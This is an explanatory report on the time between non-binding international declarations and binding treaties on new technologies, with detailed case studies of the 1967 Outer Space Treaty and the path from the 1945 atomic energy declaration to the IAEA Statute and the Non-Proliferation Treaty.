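# How long states take to turn declarations on new technologies into binding treaties

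## Declarations, treaties and how the time between them is counted

Governments worried about a new technology often respond first with a joint declaration, a statement of principles that is not legally binding. A treaty, which binds the states that join it, sometimes follows. The United Nations General Assembly adopted principles for activities in outer space in 1963, and states began signing a treaty on the subject a little over three years later. Governments have discussed other technologies for decades and still have no treaty. How long the step from declaration to treaty takes, and how often states complete it, has become a practical question now that governments are issuing declarations on artificial intelligence. Eight cases help answer it, from atomic energy, for which three governments called for international control in 1945, to AI in 2026. The answer depends heavily on what counts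 as a treaty and on where the counting starts.

### What binds and what does not

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. Conventions, protocols and covenants all count as treaties if the states that made them meant to create legal rights and duties. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to.

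The title "declaration" is also a poor guide to whether a document is binding. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word to signal that they intend no binding obligation, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong that Britain and China made in 1984 is a treaty. From here on, "declaration" means only the non-binding kind, whether a joint statement by a group of states or a resolution of the General Assembly. In a study for the Institut de Droit International (1985), a learned society of international lawyers, Krzysztof Skubiszewski classed the Assembly's resolutions as non-binding because the Assembly has no power to make law. The wording often shows whether a text is binding. The Assembly's resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit "solemnly calls upon all States" to refrain (United Nations, 1963),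 whereas a treaty would more likely use "undertake" or "shall".

### Why states declare first

One reason to adopt a declaration before a treaty is speed. The United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), a report by the Secretary-General on how states make treaties, describes declarations as a way to improve a situation while a long treaty project is still under way. Governments can also use a declaration as a guideline for the later treaty, or try its principles out in practice before fixing them in law. In human rights, adopting a declaration first became almost a habit. The United Nations lists two draft conventions, on freedom of information and on religious intolerance, that reached the Assembly before any declaration on their subjects, and the Assembly put both aside until it could consider declarations.

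There is a less flattering route to the same kind of document. Sometimes governments set out to write a treaty, find that they cannot agree on one, and settle for a non-binding resolution, as the United Nations University's *Steps in the treaty-making process* notes. And some never wanted more. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that governments, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, with looser wording or weaker obligations, to fully binding law. So a declaration may be a first step or a consolation prize, and on the day of its adoption an outsider may have trouble telling which. (Whether declarations bring treaties closer or take their place is a separate dispute.)

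### From first proposal to binding law

A proposal for a treaty can come from a government, a UN secretariat, an expert group or a campaigning organisation. The United Nations found no particular link between where a proposal comes from and what later happens to it. Many proposals are presumably dropped at once and leave little record. If enough governments like the idea, they may adopt a declaration at a summit or in the General Assembly, and the process can end there.

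To go beyond a declaration, states need a negotiating mandate, the formal decision to start work on a treaty. The member states of an international body normally make this decision, and the pace depends a good deal on which body it is. In the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, the Governing Body places a subject on the agenda of the annual conference, and the usual procedure then takes up to 30 months. The UN General Assembly has no such timetable. It often starts tentatively, and at each later session it may strengthen the project or let it weaken.

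Diplomats then negotiate the text, commonly in small groups first and larger ones later, with square brackets around whatever they still dispute. This is generally the longest part of the drafting, and a consensus rule can prolong it because any single state can block a decision. According to the United Nations University, one participant can hold up progress "almost indefinitely". In many forums consensus is only a custom, and the other states can threaten a vote if one delegation is plainly being unreasonable. Outvoting a country is less useful when its participation is needed for the treaty, however, and negotiators in that position often suspend the work.

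Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. At a diplomatic conference, it requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless they have chosen another rule. The treaty then opens for signature, sometimes on the same day. The General Assembly approved the Genocide Convention and opened it for signature in a single resolution on 9 December 1948. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, whose purpose is to write treaties, leaves about a year between adoption and opening for signature so that its staff can prepare a full report on the text.

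Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature confirms the text and expresses willingness to continue towards ratification. It also obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state agrees to be bound when it ratifies, usually after approval at home. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. They found that states with larger diplomatic missions were more likely to sign, but mission size had no reliable effect on ratification. They suggest that diplomats who have spent months on a text want their governments to sign it, but ratification then depends on ministries and legislatures that did not help draft it. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the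 number of signatories to the UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but many of them were slow to ratify it.

A treaty enters into force when it meets the conditions in its own text, typically a set number of ratifications, sometimes including those of certain kinds of states. This can take more than a decade. States concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 23 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980. Its 1986 companion, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the UN issued its reference guide in 1999. The United Nations University attributes such delays mainly to paperwork, and outright hostility is seldom the cause. Every government faces hundreds of treaties it might ratify and a few dozen new ones each year.

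### One treaty, three lengths

Suppose engineers have built an aircraft that can make rain on demand, and several governments are alarmed by their neighbours' use of it. The dates below are invented.

| Stage | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | One government, in a speech | March 1999 |
| Declaration | Forty governments at a summit | January 2000 |
| Negotiating mandate | The same governments at a follow-up meeting | July 2002 |
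| Adopted text | Diplomats at a conference | December 2002 |
| Opening for signature | Ministers at a ceremony | January 2003 |
| First ratification | One government, after a vote in its parliament | May 2004 |
| Entry into force | The thirtieth state to ratify | January 2010 |

The treaty took six months from the mandate to the signing ceremony, three years from the summit declaration to the same ceremony, and ten years from the declaration to 2010, when the rain-makers first came under a legal duty. All three figures are correct, but they cover different periods. Comparing six months for one treaty with ten years for another therefore doesn't show that the first subject was easier, because the two figures may not cover the same stages.

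For each of the eight cases, this report counts the time from the starting text to the treaty's opening for signature, and also lists entry into force. The starting text is the first joint text in which states set out principles or demands on the technology. It has a date and a public record, which a first proposal often lacks. Opening for signature is a reasonable end point because the negotiators have agreed on every word by then. Later progress depends on national parliaments and on how many ratifications the negotiators required.

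This choice has drawbacks. A treaty that is open for signature may bind nobody for years, so the second date has to be given alongside the first. The same rule can even affect the two in opposite ways. The UN's space committee works by consensus, and the United Nations observed that this may partly explain why nobody could predict how long a negotiation would last, but that it also seemed to speed up ratification afterwards. The count also leaves out any bargaining before the starting text. Some declarations follow long consideration in committees, and a treaty that comes soon after one of those will look faster than it was. Framework conventions set general duties and institutions and leave the detailed limits to later protocols, but the count still ends with the convention, however little it requires. For example, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer came in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol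 on the chemicals that deplete it came in 1987.

Even when counted the same way, the time taken varies widely, including among human rights treaties adopted by the General Assembly. The Assembly first asked for a draft convention on genocide on 11 December 1946 and adopted the convention on 9 December 1948. It asked for a draft on racial discrimination in November 1963 and adopted that convention in December 1965. But the two covenants that turned the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights into treaty law took 18 years.

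### Counting the treaties that never came

With a spread that wide, one precedent is little help in forecasting, so forecasters usually use a base rate. This is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. For someone wondering whether a new restaurant will survive, the reference class might be all the restaurants in the city, and the base rate would be the share of them that lasted five years. Most disagreement is about which cases to include. Restaurants on the same street may be a better comparison than restaurants across the city, but there are fewer of them.

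A further difficulty with treaties is that failed negotiations are much harder to find than successful ones, because they may leave no title, signing date or entry in a UN register. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, complained that most comparative research on international institutions covers only cases in which states concluded a treaty, which leaves the field without a control group. They note that scholars had credited expert networks with a critical role in creating environmental agreements, but such networks were also active on coral reefs, where states reached no agreement.

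Trade policy shows how much the missing cases matter, because failed negotiations there have been counted. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to Conclude*, used press releases, leaked cables and archived government websites to trace 68 attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate preferential trade agreements between 1980 and 2020. Of these, 31 (46%) failed. Nearly all the failures came before signature, so a list of signed agreements would have left them out. The only agreement to fail at ratification was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in the United States. Trade deals among a few countries are not closely comparable to a global treaty on a technology, so the 46% should not be applied to such treaties, but it is a reason to distrust any success rate calculated only from finished treaties.

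Konken counted a negotiation as failed once the parties had not met for two and a half years. That rule is harder to apply to talks inside international organisations because, according to the United Nations University, such a project is unlikely to be abandoned once begun, even if its prospects fade. Many of the disappointments are therefore open cases, with no treaty yet and only a minimum waiting time known. Statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a medical study ends, and they keep those patients in the data as people who survived at least that long.

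Leaving out technologies that still have no treaty makes states look faster and more successful than they are. In a hypothetical set of five technologies, three get treaties after two, four and six years, and the other two have gone 15 and 20 years without one. Counting only the finished treaties gives an average wait of four years and a success rate of 100 percent. When all five are included, the success rate so far is three in five and the median wait is six years. The average is not yet known because two cases are still open, but it is already at least 9.4 years.

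### How the eight cases were chosen

A case belongs in the set if the technology was new at the time, states issued a joint text about it, and at least some of them sought a treaty. The cases that qualify are outer space, atomic energy, the nuclear test ban, biological and chemical weapons, human cloning, cyberspace, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence in general. The last condition keeps the set finite by excluding the countless subjects on which states have no agreement and never wanted one. Dimitrov and colleagues use somewhat broader criteria. They would count an absent treaty wherever states stood to gain from one and at least one other favourable condition was present, even if nobody had opened negotiations.

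The set is weak because its cases are few and well known. With eight cases, changing one outcome moves the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. Well-known cases are also the ones in which something happened, even if it was only a long public quarrel, and the set excludes any technology on which governments never issued a joint statement. This probably makes the record look somewhat better than it was. The cases also overlap, because many of the same governments took part and the nuclear weapons cases involved some of the same bargains. The count of eight is also a judgement, since biological and chemical weapons ended up with separate treaties and could just as well count as two cases.

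## Outer space, 1963 to 1967

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. Just over nine years later, on 27 January 1967, 60 states signed a treaty on outer space at the White House. The starting text for this case is the Declaration of Legal Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 13 December 1963. The treaty opened for signature 3.1 years after the declaration and entered into force 3.8 years after it. States did not pursue a treaty for more than two years after the declaration, then agreed on the whole text in about seven months.

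### From Sputnik to the Declaration

In December 1958 the General Assembly set up a temporary Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, with 18 members. The Soviet Union objected to the choice of members and stayed away. A year later the Assembly made the committee permanent, with 24 members, and in 1961 expanded it to 28. Under the committee's consensus rule, a text passed if no member present objected.

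On 20 December 1961, in resolution 1721, the UN General Assembly agreed on the first principles: international law applies in space, all states may explore and use it, and none may claim any of it as territory. The Assembly also asked governments to report their launches to the UN. On 6 June 1962 the Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration with a fuller list of principles, and the United Arab Republic (Egypt), the United Kingdom and the United States later submitted their own drafts.

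Kolosov (1997) writes in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that most of the Soviet draft survived, but that the Soviet Union had to give up three proposals. These would have banned the use of space for war propaganda, allowed only states to operate there, and outlawed military reconnaissance satellites, which the United States was determined to keep. The Declaration allows private companies to operate in space if a state authorises and supervises them.

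American and Soviet diplomats settled the text of the Declaration between themselves. *The exclusive making of space law* (Van Eijk, 2025), a history that draws on 18 archives, describes six months of secret talks in 1963 and an agreement to resist amendments from anyone else. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, then told delegates that the Declaration was the product of "public debate on a floodlit stage".

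Relations between the two powers were improving, and in August 1963 they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. In October the Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, after both powers had said they did not intend to put any there. The Assembly adopted the Declaration unanimously in December.

The count here starts in 1963 because the Declaration was the first full set of principles and the one the treaty's drafters worked from. Resolution 1721 already contained some principles in 1961, so a strict reading of the counting rule would start the count then and add two years to the result.

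| Counting from | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1721, 20 December 1961 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Declaration, 13 December 1963 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Soviet proposal for a treaty, 30 May 1966 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* counts about five years from the first serious negotiations, in 1962. That is a fair measure of how long diplomats worked on the principles, whether as a declaration or as a treaty.

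### Two quiet years and a busy one

On the day it adopted the Declaration, the Assembly recommended that states consider putting the principles into a treaty "in the future as appropriate". For the next two years the committee worked on narrower subjects, mainly liability for damage and help for astronauts in distress. On 21 December 1965 the Assembly repeated its recommendation.

President Lyndon Johnson proposed negotiations on 7 May 1966. On 30 May the Soviet government asked the Assembly to take up an agreement on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and offered four principles but no draft. Complete drafts from both sides followed in mid-June. Kolosov dates the Soviet draft a day before the American one, but the American ambassador's covering letter in *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (Goldberg, 1966) and the Soviet letter are both dated 16 June.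 Both governments plainly cared who was first. Van Eijk quotes an American cable in which a diplomat attributes the hurry to the need to stop the Soviet treaty from being "first unveiled to public".

The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the final treaty has the wider scope. The committee's legal subcommittee met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August and again in New York in September. On 4 October the Soviet Union submitted a revised draft that included the articles agreed so far. Van Eijk found that by then the two powers had mostly finished negotiating the rest in private.

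In his *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement* of 8 December, Johnson (1966) dated progress towards the treaty from his own proposal in May. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles political and security questions, approved the treaty on 16 December, or on 17 December according to Dembling (1997), a member of the American delegation. The full Assembly adopted it unanimously on 19 December, 203 days after the Soviet proposal. The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October.

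### The Declaration and the treaty, clause by clause

All nine principles in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) reappear in the treaty, some almost word for word. Many were already worded as legal obligations, using "shall", but the Declaration's opening line says only that states "should be guided by" them.

| Subject | Declaration (principle) | Treaty (article) |
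|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | "All mankind" (1) | All countries, whatever their level of development; space is "the province of all mankind" (I) |
| Freedom to explore | Free to all states on an equal basis (2) | The same, plus freedom of scientific investigation (I) |
| Territory | No state may claim any (3) | The same (II) |
| Applicable law | International law and the UN Charter (4) | The same (III) |
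| Responsibility | States answer for their own activities and those of their companies (5) | The same (VI) |
| Interference | Consult others before a risky experiment (6) | The same, plus a duty to avoid harmful contamination (IX) |
| Space objects | The state of registry keeps control; owners keep ownership (7) | The same (VIII) |
| Damage | The launching state is liable (8) | The same (VII) |
| Astronauts | "Envoys of mankind"; states must help and return them (9) | The same, plus a duty to report dangers to astronauts (V) |
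| Weapons | Nothing | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit; no military bases on the Moon (IV) |
| Openness | Nothing | Requests to observe flights, reports on activities, visits to Moon stations (X to XII) |

Article IV is the main addition, though it contained little that was new to diplomats. Its first part forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space. This made the Assembly's demand of October 1963 binding. The second part reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. In *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997), Galloway, who had advised Congress on space law, traced the second part to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

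However, Article IV still allows states to put conventional weapons in orbit and use satellites for military purposes. India had pressed for the complete demilitarisation of space, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted it.

The last disputes were mostly about details. Van Eijk mentions the treaty's closing clauses and the terms on which one state could inspect another's buildings on the Moon. The final text allows visits on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Goldberg reported on 30 November that the negotiators still had four legal problems to resolve: the return of astronauts and spacecraft, the definition of outer space, rules for permitted uses, and activities with effects on other states' territory. They agreed on a treaty eight days later by leaving out the definition of outer space, which the treaty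 still lacks.

Some phrases that states had accepted easily in the Declaration caused more trouble when they were to become binding. The reference to states' "degree of economic or scientific development" had been in the preamble, and Brazil proposed moving it into the first article. American senators then asked whether the United States was promising to share the proceeds of its communications satellites with the whole world. Goldberg assured them that it was not, and the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee recorded this understanding. When asked about the word "province", Goldberg replied that it came from the 1963 Declaration, but Galloway checked and found that the word does not appear there.

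### Why the two powers moved in 1966

Johnson and the Soviet government had the same text available in 1964 but did not act on it. By the spring of 1966, people were much closer to reaching the Moon. A Soviet probe had landed there in February, an American one followed in early June, and both countries were preparing to send people. In his letter with the American draft, Goldberg argued that space technology was progressing too fast to delay extending the law to space. Both sides' opening proposals were about the Moon, which suggests that the prospect of a landing strongly influenced them. Neither government could be sure of arriving first, so each had reason to want a rule against territorial claims before anyone could make one. President Eisenhower had made a similar argument to the General Assembly in 1960, when he said that barriers to agreement were "lower than they will ever be again".

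The rivalry also helped. Once one side had proposed a treaty, the other did not want to be seen blocking it, and both wanted the credit. Kolosov describes a legal race alongside the one in space. Rivalry probably explains the pace in May and June better than the pace in the autumn, when the diplomats were working quietly together.

Disagreement over verification could have blocked the Outer Space Treaty. In 1960 Eisenhower had wanted the UN to verify every launch in advance, but the treaty has no such requirement. It gives states a right to visit stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not objects in orbit, where the weapons ban matters most. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that the United States might, for the first time, be accepting an arms control measure without inspection or an effective national means of detection. Secretary of State Dean Rusk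 told the senators that the government had "no doubt" it could monitor a weapons system in space.

The senators accepted this, and the ban's narrow scope made that easier. Both powers had already said they did not plan to station nuclear weapons in orbit, so neither was giving up a system it relied on, and the United States kept its reconnaissance satellites. India's broader ban would have been much harder to check, because somebody would have had to decide whether each satellite had a military purpose. Verification was no obstacle in 1967 partly because the negotiators had left out most of what would have been hard to verify.

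### How much the other states mattered

Van Eijk's main finding is that most governments had little influence on either text. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a draft first and then consulted their allies. The Americans spoke most openly to Britain, Canada and Australia and told their other allies less. India, Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone were members of the committee but were not among the allies consulted, so they first saw drafts at the meetings, if they could attend. In June 1966 the two powers called the Geneva session at about three weeks' notice. Chad missed all of the committee's 1966 sessions, and Sierra Leone missed half of the legal subcommittee's meetings that year.

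India tried hardest to change the outcome. In July 1966 its delegate, Krishna Rao, brought a complete alternative treaty to the committee, but he did not submit it after a Lebanese colleague argued that it would endanger cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. UN staff received the final text four days after the newspapers did. The First Committee could approve the treaty but no longer had any real chance to amend it.

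Kolosov, writing from the Soviet side, says that very many UN members contributed actively. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' list of negotiating documents gives this some support. It includes proposals or amendments from seven other states in the summer of 1966: Australia, Brazil, India, Italy, Japan, the United Arab Republic and the United Kingdom. But five of the seven were in the group that Washington consulted. Outsiders also had some indirect influence. NASA advised the American delegation to accept a Soviet sentence on harmful contamination because it might reassure non-aligned countries and so help both powers avoid stricter rules.

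Keeping other states out of the drafting probably saved time. India's demands on military use and contamination conflicted with the policies of both powers, and a conference that took those demands seriously could have lasted years. Van Eijk, who is sharply critical of the process, accepts that the committee produced more treaties before it admitted more developing countries in 1974 than afterwards. But the same two governments had also controlled the drafting between December 1963 and May 1966, when no treaty appeared. The small number of drafters can therefore explain why seven months were enough, but not why those months began in 1966. Other states still joined later. The treaty had 102 members by 2013, and Panama ratified it in 2023.

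### Later treaties, and weapons in space

The committee then wrote three more detailed agreements, on the rescue of astronauts (opened for signature in 1968), liability for damage (1972) and the registration of space objects (1975). Each builds on a principle in the 1963 Declaration. They reached signature more than four, eight and eleven years after the Declaration, so the general treaty was the quickest of the four. Galloway attributes their success to the fact that they dealt with practical problems that were already pressing and subjects with little political or economic content.

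The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and provides for a future international system to govern their use. By 1997 only nine states had ratified it, none of them a space power. Several more joined later, but it still has far fewer parties than the other four UN space treaties. The UN has not produced another space treaty since, though it has adopted further sets of principles on television broadcasting by satellite in 1982, on observing the Earth from space in 1986 and on nuclear power sources in 1992. None of these has become a treaty in the 34 to 44 years since, so the path from the 1963 Declaration to the 1967 treaty is unusual even within space law.

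The gap in Article IV is also still open. In 1982 a UN conference on space called it essential to prevent an arms race there. In 2008 China and Russia submitted a draft treaty against placing any weapons in space, and they submitted a revised version in June 2014. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Outer Space Treaty*, the United States objected that the 2014 draft had no effective means of verification and did not cover ground-based anti-satellite weapons. China had already shown that it had such a weapon in 2007, when it destroyed one of its own old satellites with a ground-based missile. The objection about verification is harder to reconcile with the US decision in 1967 to accept the orbital ban in Article IV without inspection. However, a ban on all weapons is harder to verify, because many ordinary spacecraft could also be used to damage others.

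The subject is now before a UN working group open to all member states. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group is to submit recommendations and holds two sessions a year from 2025 to 2028. Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025) reports that old disagreements hampered the first session. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, reports that the second session reached substantive issues, but that the United States and Israel opposed the General Assembly's yearly resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The group met for a third time in July 2026. In December, Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), summarising a report by the magazine Breaking Defense, said the second year of talks had achieved very little.

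The United States is planning a missile defence system called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. Raju writes that if it goes ahead, it will be the first time a state has openly deployed weapon systems there. Conventional interceptors would not breach Article IV, and the working group has no mandate to negotiate a treaty that would forbid them.

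## Control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1970

On 15 November 1945, three months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. Their declaration is the starting text for this case. A treaty on the peaceful uses of atomic energy opened for signature 10.9 years after the declaration, and one against the spread of nuclear weapons 22.6 years after it. The three leaders had asked for atomic weapons to be removed from national arsenals, and neither treaty achieved this.

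### The declaration and the Baruch Plan

In the declaration (Truman Library, 1945), the three leaders accepted that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that would reciprocate, but would hold back industrial details until there were enforceable safeguards. They also wanted the United Nations, then three weeks old, to set up a commission that would propose ways to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied from those that did not.

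The Soviet government agreed to the commission in December, which surprised the American secretary of state. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, its only condition was that the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, on security matters. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution and gave it four tasks taken almost word for word from the declaration. The voting record for the resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946), shows 47 votes in favour and none against. The UN mandate came ten weeks after the three governments issued their declaration.

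*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American proposal to a State Department report of March 1946, written largely by a panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel did not believe that inspectors could police dangerous plants under national control, so it wanted an international authority to own them. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as the American representative, adopted most of the panel's plan and presented his version to the Commission on 14 June.

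*The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would have controlled uranium and thorium supplies, licensed and inspected harmless work, and held the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. This would have made inspection simpler, because nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, and inspectors who found one would not need to work out what its owners intended.

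Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only once the control system was working. Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. A committee would then work out methods of control. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. The Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home that evening that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had all supported Baruch's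 approach.

### Why the talks failed

Each proposal required the other side to give up its advantage first. Baruch's Authority would have begun by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, while the Americans still had their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's convention would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building their own. With American troops leaving Europe, the United States relied on those bombs to deter the Soviet army.

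Much of the argument was about the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a country that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war.

The Americans also expected their lead to last. As late as 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

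Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, before talks on international control began. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that his government still adjusted its public position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet case was weak because it appeared to reject verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with inspection bodies under the Security Council. The proposal may have been only an effort to look reasonable. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

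Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Their account relies mainly on American history, because less is available on Soviet decisions, but the cables support the same conclusion.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, but the Australian delegation had cabled the result home on the evening of the 30th. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the majority achieved little.

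The talks then took years to end. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an inspection commission with limited rights, still subject to the veto. In May 1948, according to the US government chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*, the Commission voted 9 to 2 to adjourn indefinitely. The Office of the Historian records that the Commission's working committee met again in 1949 and found that further discussion would serve "no useful purpose". The General Assembly dissolved the Commission in January 1952 and gave its tasks to a new Disarmament Commission.

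### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA Statute

By the end of 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested atomic bombs. On 8 December, in his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) made a much smaller proposal to the General Assembly. Governments with nuclear material would contribute some of it, in small amounts at first, to an international bank, and a new agency would allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. Eisenhower recommended the idea partly because states could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of negotiating worldwide inspection.

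The Soviet government at first wanted a ban on using nuclear weapons before an international atomic agency was created, but later dropped this condition. Twelve states, including both superpowers, agreed on a draft in Washington in early 1956. More than eighty then discussed it for over a month in New York and approved it unanimously. On 26 October 1956, 2.9 years after Eisenhower's speech, seventy of them signed the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Michigan Law Review's *Atoms for Peace* called this agreement "truly remarkable" for a subject with such consequences for security. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957.

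The agency was much less than Eisenhower had wanted. Fischer's *Looking back* lists four main tasks that he had in mind for it, and finds that by 1957 none was likely to be achieved soon. The most important was to reduce American and Soviet stocks of nuclear material until neither country had enough for a surprise knockout blow. Neither gave up its arsenal, and the agency's inspectors could check only projects that it assisted or that states chose to submit. India still objected to the inspection rules because they would apply to countries that received help but not to those that already had bombs.

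### From the Irish resolution to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA Statute did not prohibit countries from building their own nuclear weapons. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the problem at the UN in 1958. Irish resolutions passed in 1959 and 1960, but the Soviet Union abstained on one and the United States on the other. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a third, which called for an agreement that states with nuclear weapons would not give others control of them or help others make them, and that states without them would not make or acquire them.

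The two superpowers now agreed on the aim, but they spent the next several years arguing about West Germany. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. American officials hoped a share in it would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, while the Soviet government feared it would help West Germany get one. In August 1965 the United States submitted a draft treaty that would have allowed such a force if an existing nuclear power kept a veto over firing the missiles. The Soviet draft of September 1965 would have banned the force.

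The deadlock eased because Washington lost interest in the Multilateral Force, the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. Several allies disliked the idea, and Johnson had stopped pressing for it by the end of 1964. In December 1966 NATO created a planning group that gave West Germany and other allies a say in nuclear strategy without any share in the weapons. American and Soviet negotiators had meanwhile found wording that both could accept. Nuclear states would not transfer weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out the fleet. The wording did not mention the American bombs already in allied countries under American guard, and the Soviet Union did not insist on their removal. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva.

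Both superpowers also had more reason to cooperate than in 1946. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, which raised the prospect of many more nuclear states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a literature review, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit further spread. This helps explain why they negotiated seriously, but it explains the date less well, because they were already vulnerable to each other during the years they spent arguing about NATO.

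States without the bomb then bargained over the drafts, under which they would forgo it while the five countries that had tested one before 1967 kept theirs. In return they obtained a separate article in which all parties promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article has no deadline, but the 1967 drafts had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. These states also secured stronger promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology and a 25-year limit on the treaty's first term, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. India considered the obligations unequal and refused to sign.

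The General Assembly endorsed the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July and entered into force on 5 March 1970, after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it. The parties made it permanent in 1995.

### Safeguards, one state at a time

The identical drafts of August 1967 left the article on inspection blank. Six Western European countries already had their own inspectors through Euratom, their joint atomic energy body, and wanted to keep them. The Soviet Union did not want West Germany's neighbours certifying that West Germany had no bomb. The final text requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, but allows states to conclude the necessary agreement alone or as a group. The original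 parties had to start talks with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and finish them within another 18 months.

These agreements had to come later because much of the detail depended on what each country had. Inspectors needed to know which plants existed, what records their operators kept and where to take measurements. West Germany and Japan also had large civilian industries, and feared that inspection would put them at a disadvantage against competitors in the nuclear states, which the treaty did not require to accept any. They wanted to know the terms before they ratified. An IAEA committee drew up a standard text in 1970 and 1971, and Finland's agreement, the first based on it, entered into force in February 1972. The one for Euratom's members without nuclear weapons did so only in February 1977. Many countries with little or no nuclear material missed the deadline,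 some by decades. (Forecasters can treat these agreements as a reference class of their own.)

The Security Council veto also survived. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA can inspect a country and report it to the Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. The non-proliferation system therefore works without an authority that owns the dangerous plants and without punishment that no great power can block, both of which Baruch had considered essential.

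### Three starting dates

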